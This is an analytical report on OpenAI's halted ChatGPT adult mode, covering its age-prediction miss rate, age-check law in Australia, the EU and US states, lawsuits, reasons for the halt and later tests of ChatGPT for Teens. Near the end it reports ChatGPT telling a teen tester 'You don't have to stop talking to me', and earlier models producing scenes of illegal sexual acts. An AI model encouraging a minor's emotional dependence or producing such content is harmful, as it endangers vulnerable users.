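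The codes allow age prediction. Their list of acceptable methods includes AI that estimates age "based on relevant data inputs", alongside photo ID, facial age estimation and credit card checks. Asking users their age isn't enough on its own. *Phase 2 online safety codes*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes one option as inference from account data or user behaviour, which fairly describes OpenAI's system.

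To justify a 12 percent miss rate, a provider has to consider accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness, and be able to show that its measures are reasonable and proportionate to the risk. According to a note in the codes, a check isn't necessarily inappropriate just because some users get around it. But the note is about circumvention, and a 15-year-old whom the model misclassifies as an adult hasn't circumvented the check.

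OpenAI would have had trouble showing that age prediction alone was reasonable, since it already had selfie and document checks available through Persona. Relying only on government ID would also have been risky, because eSafety says fairness means offering more than one method and not depending on government ID alone. A face check, with a document as one of several fallbacks, would have suited the Australian rules much better than either.

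eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) explains that the regulator pursues systemic failures and not single incidents in which a child gets through. A service that let in one minor in eight would look like a systemic failure. Chatbots that can generate sexually explicit material were also among eSafety's first priorities for 2026, and a company that breaches a direction to comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

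### European Union

The main EU duty comes from Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. It requires platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The article does not set an error limit or prescribe a method for age checks.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how to comply. They recommend age verification for pornography and describe age estimation as better suited to lower risks. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has done enough. A company that restricted access to pornography with behavioural prediction alone would go against them even if its miss rate were 2 percent.

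It is unclear whether any of this would have applied to adult mode. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public at their request, and a private chat doesn't fit that definition well. The Act also requires very large search engines to assess and reduce risks to minors, among other duties. ChatGPT's search function might bring OpenAI under those duties, but they concern the risks of a whole service and include no specific rule on age checks.

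European privacy law limits how strict a check can be. In a February 2025 statement quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the European Data Protection Board said age assurance should be "the least intrusive possible". A company that demanded a passport from every adult could therefore also face legal trouble, particularly if a check on the user's own phone would have worked.

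### United States

Until 2025 it was uncertain whether American states could require age checks for online pornography. On 27 June that year the Supreme Court ruled in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* that they could, upholding a Texas law by six votes to three.

The case depended on how strictly the court should review the law. The challengers wanted strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that states may keep such material from minors, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. The ruling makes it harder for adults to challenge age checks on constitutional grounds, but it doesn't require any company to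 carry them out.

The Texas law applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. People use ChatGPT mostly for other things, so even with adult mode, such material would probably have stayed well below that share. Kansas sets the threshold at a quarter, and South Dakota and Wyoming have no such minimum, so a general chatbot would be more likely to be covered there. However, these laws are hard to apply to text that doesn't exist until a user asks for it, and a court might well refuse to extend them to it.

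If the Texas law did apply, the 12 percent would hardly matter, because a guess based on what someone chats about, and when, doesn't obviously fit any of the methods the law allows. Those are digital ID, government ID or a commercially reasonable method based on transactional data, such as education or employment records.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that respond like humans and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, which probably describes ChatGPT. The law doesn't require operators to check anyone's age, and its special protections for minors apply only to users the operator knows are minors. For those users, the operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

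Under that rule, a minor whom the system classifies as an adult does not appear to count as a known minor, so OpenAI would owe that user none of the special protections. A system that missed more minors would therefore leave the company with fewer users to protect. The law is meant to make companies careful about children, but it gives them little reason to identify which users are minors.

Congress hadn't passed an age-check requirement for chatbots by the time OpenAI halted adult mode. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the closest proposal, the GUARD Act, in October 2025, and it was still a bill in March 2026. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, restricts the collection of data from children under 13, so it doesn't protect a 16-year-old who gets into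 an erotic chat.

### Consumer law before the March decision

OpenAI also had to consider laws that don't mention age checks. Consumer protection law prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, and negligence law requires reasonable care. Neither has an exemption for text or for general chatbots, so OpenAI could have complied with every age-check rule above and still faced a lawsuit.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to provide information on the chatbots' possible negative effects on children and teenagers. The inquiry was a study at that stage, and the orders didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

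State attorneys general had been more confrontational. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI* describes a letter that 44 of them sent to OpenAI and eleven other companies in August 2025 about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. The most damaging evidence it cites is about Meta, whose internal documents had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. In December, another group of 42 wrote to technology companies about flattering and delusional chatbot responses. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case by a state.

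By March, OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect that a state might sue it if adult mode reached minors, though no state had yet sued it over ChatGPT.

### Florida's lawsuit, after the decision

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue, more than two months after OpenAI halted adult mode, so the lawsuit can't have caused the halt. It is useful mainly because it shows how a state would challenge a weak age gate.

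The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever" and that the paid version asks for an age but can't verify it. Florida's claim about unfair practices is less definite, since it accuses OpenAI both of requiring no age verification and of requiring none that is adequate. The complaint doesn't mention adult mode, age prediction or the 12 percent figure.

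Florida's claim that ChatGPT has no gatekeeping is overstated, since OpenAI was already running age prediction. Florida is more convincing when it points out that people can use ChatGPT without an account and that a child under 13 can enter a false date of birth. It alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use the chatbot.

Several of Florida's legal theories would have applied with more force to adult mode:

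- **Unfair practices.** Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair.
- **Negligence.** The state argues that OpenAI had a duty to take care in designing ChatGPT and failed to test it adequately.
- **Defective design.** One of the state's arguments is that OpenAI could have reduced foreseeable harm with a reasonable alternative design.
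- **Misrepresentation.** Florida objects to OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default".

If OpenAI had launched erotica behind age prediction alone, a state like Florida could have used the company's internal 12 percent figure to help show that OpenAI knew roughly how many minors the gate would miss. The state could also have pointed to the selfie and document checks that OpenAI already offered as an obvious alternative design. Under California's SB 243, OpenAI benefits from not knowing which users are minors, but in a case like Florida's, launching despite a known error rate could have counted heavily against it.

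In a statement carried by the broadcaster KRDO, OpenAI defended itself by citing its age prediction tool, its protective experience for minors and its practice of giving that experience to users whose age is in doubt. These measures answer the allegation that OpenAI does nothing, but to answer the allegation that its checks are inadequate, the company would have to show how many minors they identify.

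### The investigations and suits that followed

Later in June a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, and the company said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). New York and California led the investigation, which covers how ChatGPT interacts with minors, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

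On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to strengthen its protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The reported allegations concern delusions, dangerous medical advice, self-harm and violence, not erotica.

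The states' suits against OpenAI could involve large sums. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It had replied similarly to the 12 percent report in March. This response is a reasonable start to a negligence defence, because the law requires reasonable care, not perfection. But a court would still need to know how many minors the system misses, how many of them OpenAI could have caught with the checks it already had, and what the missed minors could access.

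## How much the age errors weighed in the decision to halt

OpenAI delayed adult mode twice before halting it, and gave a different reason each time. In December 2025 it said it wanted better age prediction. In early March 2026 it said it had more urgent work, and when it halted the project later that month, it said it wanted to research the long-term effects of explicit chats. OpenAI therefore cited age only for the first delay. It may have had reasons it didn't publicise, though, and people familiar with the project described other problems to both the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times.

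### December 2025: waiting for age prediction

OpenAI might well have missed Altman's original December deadline even with a perfect way of telling adults from minors. Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that his remark about erotica was unplanned and surprised the company's PR team. Tangermann, summarising the Journal, writes that it also surprised many staff and executives, which ruled out an imminent launch.

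Still, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, had said publicly that the company wanted better age prediction before launching adult mode. Her statement is the most direct evidence that age prediction held the feature back, and the dates fit. OpenAI was still testing age prediction in November and didn't start the rollout until 20 January, so it wasn't ready in December.

A competing explanation is that OpenAI delayed adult mode because of a "code red", which Altman declared in a 1 December memo to staff calling for a surge of work on ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), he called it a critical time for ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that the push would delay other efforts, such as autonomous agents and advertising. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* reports that the code red also triggered the delay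 to adult mode, which gave the team more time to work on age checks.

eWeek may have mixed up two delays, however. It lists the memo's priorities as intelligence, personality and proactivity, which are almost exactly the priorities OpenAI gave in March. Bloomberg reported at the time that Altman hadn't said exactly which fixes should come first.

The two explanations could also both be true. If Altman moved engineers to ChatGPT's core features, work on age prediction may have slowed too. Simo also had a reason to prefer the age explanation, since a company looks better waiting to protect children than waiting because its rivals are catching up.

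Even if Simo gave the main reason, the 12 percent miss rate may not have been the problem she had in mind. The date of that figure isn't public. It may be what worried her if it came from the November tests, but it can't have caused a delay in December if it came from February.

### March 2026: more urgent work

An OpenAI spokesperson told Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, that the company was delaying adult mode a second time to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, including making ChatGPT more intelligent, more personalised and more proactive. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* reproduces the statement. Android Authority concluded that the team didn't appear to have hit any obstacles and was just shifting priorities.

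But OpenAI also said in the statement that it needed more time to get the experience right, which suggests that the feature was unfinished and that other priorities were not the only reason for the delay.

According to Weatherbed's account of the Journal's 15 March report, internal concerns and technical challenges with the safeguards also contributed to the delay. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while still blocking non-consensual sex and child sexual abuse.

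It is unclear whether OpenAI admitted that internal concerns and technical challenges played a role in the decision. The Decoder writes that it did, but Weatherbed attributes the claim to the Journal's reporting. Weatherbed's version is probably safer, because OpenAI made no such admission in its statement to Heath.

It is also unclear whether the technical challenges included age prediction. Weatherbed mentions the 12 percent right after the moderation problems but doesn't call it a cause of the delay. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* does list the age errors among the challenges that complicated the launch. This is a reasonable reading of the Journal's report, but it could also be a summariser's guess at how the parts of the story are connected.

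TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* suggested a motive unrelated to the feature's defects. OpenAI had just signed a contract with the US military, its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, had resigned over it, and a substantial number of users seemed to be leaving. TechRadar thought it unsurprising that the company would want to avoid another argument about what AI should be used for. The article cites nobody at OpenAI for this motive, so it is speculation about the timing.

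The age errors had not halted adult mode at this point. According to Tangermann, the Journal reported that OpenAI aimed to launch it in about a month.

### The halt: what OpenAI said

About ten days later, OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that adult mode was on hold indefinitely. According to Engadget, the company gave two reasons. It wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and on users' attachment to AI before making any product decision, because there wasn't yet enough "empirical evidence", and it wanted to drop "side quests" and focus on productivity tools such as coding assistants. When the news agency AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add".

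When OpenAI discussed age prediction with the Financial Times, it only defended the system. Futurism quotes the same reply about industry standards that the company had given the Journal, and Business Today adds that OpenAI was still working on the system's accuracy.

The research explanation is only partly new. Outlook Business, in its account of the Journal's story, reported that OpenAI already planned to study the long-term effects of adult mode while it still intended to launch. In mid-March, OpenAI apparently thought it could launch without waiting for the results, but by the end of the month it had decided to wait. It hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Its advisers' warnings about emotional dependence can't be the whole explanation, because it had heard them in January and carried on.

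### The halt: what unnamed sources said

The Financial Times' sources described objections from staff and investors. Business Today writes that OpenAI had debated internally whether to scrap adult mode, and that this debate had contributed to the earlier delays.

Some employees doubted that a sexual chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. The Next Web reports that they found it hard to reconcile that mission with the engineering effort the feature needed. One former senior employee told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". Engadget writes that this person left over the issue, while Business Today writes only that it contributed to their departure. The former employee's objection concerns attachment to chatbots, so it would apply to adult users even if age checks kept out every minor.

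Two people familiar with the matter said investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". Erotica might have earned a decent amount by most companies' standards, but subscriptions for explicit chat were unlikely to make much difference to OpenAI's finances. Futurism reports that the company was losing billions of dollars a quarter and planned to spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure over four years.

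The feature had a stronger commercial case than investors seem to have acknowledged. Axios put ChatGPT's audience at 900 million weekly users, of whom only 50 million were consumer subscribers, so OpenAI had good reason to look for features that people would pay for. Its investors evidently preferred products for the workplace. According to The Next Web, they were more interested in a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants.

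Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the Financial Times, which attributes the growing pushback to unhealthy attachments and to the danger that the chatbot would "expose minors to problematic sexual content". This is good evidence that worry about minors contributed to the halt. It doesn't show how much of that worry came from the miss rate, since people had expected teenagers to get access long before any newspaper published a figure for it.

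### Models that wrote the wrong kind of erotica

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid explicit content, and for adult mode it had to undo part of that training while leaving the rest intact. The Next Web reports that engineers found this harder than expected. When they used datasets that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of illegal acts, including bestiality and incest, and the engineers had trouble filtering these out.

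Other retellings place the difficulty at different stages. According to Business Today, OpenAI had to remove illegal or harmful material from the data. According to Axios, the company struggled during testing to remove references to such acts. These could easily be the same problem, since material left in the training data tends to appear in the model's output.

Engadget attributes this part of the story to two people familiar with the matter. It fits what the Journal's sources described earlier in the month, although the two outlets may have spoken to the same people.

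Better age checks would not have helped with this problem, because a 40-year-old who had shown a passport could have received the same scenes as a teenager who had got past the checks.

### Grok and Sora

Investors had recently seen xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, get into trouble for handling sexual content badly. Users of its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexualised images of real people, including children. According to TechSpot, this led some regions to ban Grok and forced xAI to make changes. Users could still make such images after xAI issued a fix, Axios reports, and in mid-March lawyers for three teenagers sued the company in California.

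The Grok scandal is only loosely comparable to adult mode. OpenAI planned to offer only text, while Grok's worst failures were images. The concern about children in the Grok scandal was mostly that they appeared in the pictures, whereas the 12 percent figure is about children who use the chatbot. An investor frightened by Grok might have turned against adult mode without hearing about age prediction.

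OpenAI closed Sora, its AI video app, the same week it halted adult mode. The Next Web writes that Sora used vast computing resources relative to its revenue, and that its closure ended a deal in which Disney had planned to invest $1 billion. Axios groups both decisions with OpenAI's retreat from Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT.

OpenAI retreated from adult mode, Sora and a shopping feature within a few days, which looks more like one decision about strategy than a response to age errors. Nobody has suggested that age errors ended the shopping feature. Sora is an imperfect parallel, though, because OpenAI could save a lot of computing power by shutting it down. Adult mode hadn't launched, and generating text takes much less computing power than generating video, so stopping adult mode mainly freed engineers' time and removed a risk.

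Gus Hurwitz of the University of Pennsylvania's law school told Axios that he would see the halt first as "simply a pure business decision", like the closure of Sora. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could come as early as the fourth quarter, and Hurwitz thought this was a bad time to frighten investors with legal or political uncertainty. Jessica Ji, the Georgetown analyst, pointed instead to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

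Hurwitz's explanation doesn't rule out the age errors as a factor, because an age check that lets minors through is one source of legal uncertainty. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and had told investors that week that they were one of the top risks to its business. A "business decision" can take several problems into account, so the phrase doesn't show which one mattered most.

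### What a perfect age check would have changed

The table lists the reasons people gave for the halt and whether a perfect age check would have removed each one. This is one way to judge how much the age errors mattered.

| Reason for the halt | Where it comes from | Would a perfect age check have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Minors could get into explicit chats | Unnamed sources | Yes, apart from borrowed accounts |
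| Users could become attached to the chatbot | OpenAI and unnamed sources | Only for minors |
| Models produced scenes of illegal acts | Unnamed sources | No |
| The feature didn't fit OpenAI's mission | Unnamed sources, describing staff | Mostly not |
| The upside was too small for the risk | Unnamed sources, describing investors | Partly, by reducing the risk |
| It distracted from core products | OpenAI | No |
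| It could unsettle investors before a listing | Commentators | Partly |

With a perfect age check, OpenAI might have launched adult mode, because investors probably feared reports of minors using it most. But the company would still have had models that sometimes wrote about incest, some staff who disliked the feature, and investors who wanted it to work on something else. Those problems could explain the halt even without age errors.

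### The case that age errors were decisive

In December, Simo described better age prediction as a condition for launching adult mode, and OpenAI never announced that it had met that condition. By the time of the halt, the Financial Times was reporting an error rate above 10 percent. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI waited for age prediction that worked, didn't get it and gave up.

The age errors also strengthened other objections. The Next Web argues that they increased investors' concern about reputation, and Axios reports that the error rate made OpenAI itself concerned about minors' access. The Next Web gives no source for its argument and is a little careless with details. For example, it dates the closure of Sora to Monday, while Engadget and Axios say Tuesday, and it values OpenAI at $300 billion, while The Decoder gives $730 billion. Its reasoning is still sound, because if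 investors were weighing a small gain against a large risk, anything that increased the risk counted against the feature.

The errors could also have reduced the gain, because stricter checks would have lost OpenAI some of its adult customers. Investors already thought the potential gain was small.

The Journal's publication of the miss rate may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI's staff presumably knew the rate already, but after 15 March so did journalists, regulators and anyone considering a lawsuit, and OpenAI would have launched adult mode with the rate already public. No source reports that this changed anyone's mind, but it would help explain why OpenAI still planned in mid-March to launch and had halted the project by the end of the month.

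### The case that they were secondary

That same change of plan is also the main evidence that the age errors were not the deciding factor. OpenAI had apparently known about the 12 percent figure and was still aiming to launch within weeks. No account of the halt describes age prediction getting suddenly worse in the ten days that followed, so something else was probably decisive, and the new focus on core products is an obvious candidate.

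This argument is weaker if the 12 percent was out of date. The system had missed that share of minors "at one point", and OpenAI may have been willing to launch because the rate had since come down. In that case, the plan shows only that OpenAI was satisfied with some lower rate, which it hasn't published. But the plan would still suggest that age errors weren't the reason for the halt, unless the Financial Times' figure of over 10 percent was current and described the same kind of error.

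OpenAI could also have dealt with the errors by sending everyone who wanted adult mode to Persona for a stricter check. That could have greatly reduced the errors, so stopping indefinitely would have been a strange response if age had been the only obstacle. Perhaps OpenAI thought too few adults would agree to the check, but then the small market was as much an obstacle as the age errors were.

OpenAI's stated reason for the halt doesn't mention age, but that omission is much weaker evidence. The company uses the same age prediction to decide who gets the teen protections, and it was facing lawsuits from teenagers' families. If it had announced that the system wasn't good enough for adult mode, the families' lawyers would have asked why it was good enough for the teen protections. It was easier to explain the halt as a wish to do more research on attachment.

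Secondhand accounts of the Financial Times report mostly put other causes ahead of the age errors. According to heise online, criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were reportedly decisive, and the age errors added to the risk. The Next Web also says the investors' objection may have been the deciding factor. Sriram's short Reuters item mentions the refocus on core products and worries about the effect of sexualised AI on society, but not age prediction.

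Age prediction seems to have become a less important cause over time. It was probably one of the main reasons for the December delay, when the system wasn't ready. It may have contributed to the March delay, though the reports are more definite about moderation's role. By the time of the halt, it was one of several unsolved problems with a feature that OpenAI's investors didn't much want, and the company could have reached the same decision without it.

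### What would settle it

The most useful document would be OpenAI's launch criteria for adult mode, if it wrote any. If those criteria set a maximum miss rate and age prediction still exceeded it in late March, the case that age errors were decisive would be very strong. If the team responsible for age checks had already approved the launch, the errors were secondary. If the plan was to send every user to Persona, the accuracy of age prediction hardly mattered to the halt, whatever its effect on the schedule in December.

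A record of the meeting where OpenAI decided to stop would also help, as would its correspondence with investors. The investors may have asked about the age gate in particular, or they may have objected to erotica in general without knowing about the miss rate.

Simo would be the best witness, because she publicly connected the first delay to age prediction and ran the part of the company that was building the feature. Ryan Beiermeister, the product policy chief who had warned that keeping teenagers out would be hard, could testify about December, but OpenAI dismissed her in January, so she would know much less about the halt. The states now suing OpenAI could demand such records and testimony, but their reported allegations don't concern erotica, so their lawyers may have no reason to ask.

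## Whether ChatGPT has become better at recognising minors

OpenAI relies more heavily on age prediction than it did when it halted adult mode in March 2026, but it has published no evidence that the system now misses fewer minors. In the best outside test, published in October, accounts stayed in the adult version of ChatGPT even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13. However, the test didn't measure how often the system misses minors, and its result has several possible explanations.

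### ChatGPT for Teens relies on the same prediction

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which combines stricter content limits with study tools and more parental controls. Users who give an age between 13 and 17 get it automatically, as does anyone the system estimates to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said teenagers wouldn't need to open a new account or change anything (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI expected to finish the rollout within two weeks.

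According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT for Teens uses the same app and model as regular ChatGPT. Extra settings and safeguards are switched on for users known or believed to be 13 to 17. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group.

The launch made it worse for a minor to be mistaken for an adult, because that minor doesn't get the teen version's rules, which address the emotional dependence that OpenAI's Expert Council had warned about. In the teen version, ChatGPT isn't supposed to use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings, and it reminds users more often to take breaks.

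OpenAI says on its help page that it shows no ads in accounts it predicts belong to minors, so it now loses advertising revenue whenever it mistakes an adult for a teenager. This gives it another reason to keep such false alarms low, even if it then fails to identify more minors, though there is no evidence that OpenAI set its threshold with ads in mind.

An updated prediction can move an existing account into ChatGPT for Teens, so the system has repeated chances to identify a minor it missed at first. Its miss rate is therefore probably lower for old accounts than for new ones.

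Accounts can also leave the teen version if ChatGPT "determines" that the owner is 18 or older. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a new prediction is enough. If it is, a 16-year-old could lose the protections without doing anything.

### No accuracy figure since March

OpenAI gave no miss rate when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, and its help page still has none. In August, it started publishing under-18 test results in the system cards that report its safety tests of new models. But those tests measure how a model treats a user whom the system already considers a minor, not how often the system recognises one.

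The public therefore appears to have no miss rate more recent than the 12 percent reported in the Wall Street Journal, and still no false alarm rate. In its launch post, OpenAI promised to "measure and publish what we are learning" about teenagers' use of ChatGPT. The accuracy of age prediction would obviously belong in those findings.

The system may well have improved. OpenAI has had months to refine it, and many accounts now have a longer history for it to analyse. However, adults' appeals mostly help OpenAI avoid mistaking adults for minors, and do less to help it find the teenagers it has missed.

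ChatGPT has also grown to more than a billion weekly users in September, according to an OpenAI claim cited by the Youth AI Safety Institute. If one in eight is still a minor, as in the earlier estimate, an unchanged miss rate of 12 percent would now leave about 15 million minors undetected each week, up from 12 million. OpenAI would have to cut the rate to under 10 percent to keep the number at 12 million.

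### The accounts that never switched

The institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts in total. It ran a full set of tests in July and early August, before that month's launch, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after confirming that its teen accounts were in the new version. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it could offer them something safe.

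Most of this concerned accounts that ChatGPT already treated as teenagers'. To test age prediction, the institute used accounts registered to adults. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes what the testers did:

1. Over a week, they sent roughly 1,000 prompts that hinted at their supposed age. They mentioned starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework.
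2. When nothing happened, they wrote repeatedly that they were 13.
3. ChatGPT acknowledged this in a reply about how much 13-year-olds differ in their growth, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

Neither Fowler's description of this test nor the institute's summary gives the number of accounts. Fowler writes as a member of the institute, so the two are one source.

OpenAI's response, as Fowler reports it, addressed missing parental alerts and did not explain why the adult accounts didn't switch. The testers had received no alerts on newly linked accounts, even after up to an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. OpenAI then disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on such accounts. The institute replied that it had seen failures well beyond that window.

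ChatGPT could discuss being 13 with someone and still treat them as an adult, probably because conversation and age prediction are handled by separate systems. The chatbot reads the conversation and replies to it, while another model predicts age from signals such as activity times and general topics. That model may give little or no weight to a particular sentence about the user's age.

OpenAI said in both September 2025 and January 2026 that it would default to the under-18 experience when it wasn't confident of a user's age. Users who keep saying they are 13 have at least put their age in doubt, so either the model still classified these users as adults with high confidence, or OpenAI didn't apply the default. OpenAI could have a sensible reason, since a novelist might write as a 13-year-old narrator and a parent might type a question in a child's words, but I can't think of one that would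 reassure a parent much.

### How far to trust the test

The testers were presumably adults, which is an obvious weakness of the test. If so, the system classified their accounts correctly, even though the institute tried hard to get them classified as minors.

A real 13-year-old's account would differ from a tester's in ways that are hard to fake. A tester might use ChatGPT on a weekday morning, when most 13-year-olds are at school. The testers also sent about 140 prompts a day between them, which could be unusual for a teenager if there were only a few accounts. Parents and teachers also ask about puberty and middle-school homework, so those topics are weaker clues to a user's age than they seem.

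A week may also be too short a test. If the testers opened the accounts for the test, the model had no earlier behaviour to analyse, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that the model would have identified a real teenager later. Fowler objects that seven days is a long time for a child to be without the protections. Both points are fair, because a system could have a low miss rate after three months and still leave nearly every new account unprotected for its first few weeks.

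Because of that delay, a teenager could open an account with a false date of birth and ask adult mode for erotica the same evening, before the system had any evidence of their real age. OpenAI could have addressed this by requiring accounts to have existed for a minimum period or by sending new users to Persona, its outside identity checker.

Still, the result is hard to square with the 12 percent figure. Suppose the test accounts were typical of minors' accounts, each with a 12 percent chance of being missed independently of the others. The chance that the system would miss two out of two is about 1.4 percent, and for three out of three it is about 0.2 percent. So at least one of these is probably true:

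- The system misses far more than 12 percent of the minors who register as adults.
- It usually needs more than a week to recognise them.
- The testers didn't look like minors to it.

The third explanation could account for the whole result, so we can't tell from the test whether the system has become better or worse since March. The test does show that a user can strongly hint that they are 13, and then say so outright, without triggering the switch.

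The institute takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates, though it says it has complete editorial independence. A donor might want a gentle review of its own product or a harsh one of a competitor's. The "unacceptable" rating makes the first bias, at least, look unlikely here. Common Sense Media also campaigned for a law requiring age assurance, so it had some interest in finding OpenAI's current checks inadequate. But OpenAI backed the same measure, and it could easily refute the finding by publishing its own miss rate.

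### Whether the protections work on minors it recognises

Correctly guessing that a user is a minor protects them only if the teen protections then work. There is fairly good evidence that they work for explicit sexual content. The Youth AI Safety Institute harshly criticised most of the product but found that ChatGPT's refusals of explicit sexual role play held up.

This test is slightly easier to pass than it seems, because ChatGPT is supposed to refuse explicit role play with adults too. If adult mode had been running, the refusals would have depended on the teen protections alone, but the institute had no way to test that.

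OpenAI's own tests come closer. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card published on 6 August, the company reported results against its under-18 rules for the first time. The tests use some of the hardest examples from real conversations, including deliberate attempts to get round the rules. A perfect score is 1. These are the two categories most relevant to adult mode:

| Model | Sexual content | Emotional reliance |
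|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.888 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.962 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.971 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.984 | 0.927 |

Most of the improvement on sexual content came with the May update. OpenAI reports gains for the GPT-5.6 models in this category but no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions, so the latest gains could be noise. The models have barely changed on emotional reliance.

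According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, improved again, scoring higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including sexual content and emotional reliance. The largest gains were in two categories, eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. This might be expected, since GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 0.808 and 0.865 in those categories, which left much more room to improve than its 0.971 out of 1 on sexual content.

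Two cheaper models followed on 22 September. GPT-6 Sol beat its predecessor in all six categories. GPT-6 Luna beat its predecessor in five and did worse on self-harm, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

OpenAI attributes the improvement to a change in Astra's post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. It built the under-18 rules into this stage so that the model would apply them more consistently when told that a user was known or predicted to be a minor. This training does not help minors whom the system has classed as adults.

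None of these scores is a failure rate for ordinary use. OpenAI chose difficult cases on purpose and warns against reading the results as frequencies. Even so, they help to show where the bigger problem lies. Suppose adult mode had launched on prediction alone, with a 12 percent miss rate, and ChatGPT had refused 97.1 percent of the recognised minors who asked for explicit chat:

- About 85 percent of all minors who asked would have been refused.
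- With perfect refusals, the share would have risen to 88 percent.
- With perfect recognition, it would have risen to 97 percent.

ChatGPT probably refuses more reliably in ordinary use than in OpenAI's hardest cases, so there is even less to gain from improving its refusals. OpenAI has been publishing scores for these refusals, which already work fairly well, but not for how often the system fails to recognise minors, which would matter more for an adult mode.

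The teen protections look weaker outside sexual content. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that the new version didn't act very differently from the old one on parental alerts, friend-like behaviour or homework. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI's scores on emotional reliance were flat, which is consistent with Torney's comparison.

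Some results got worse after the launch. When the institute's clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of responses before the launch and 23 percent after it. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent.

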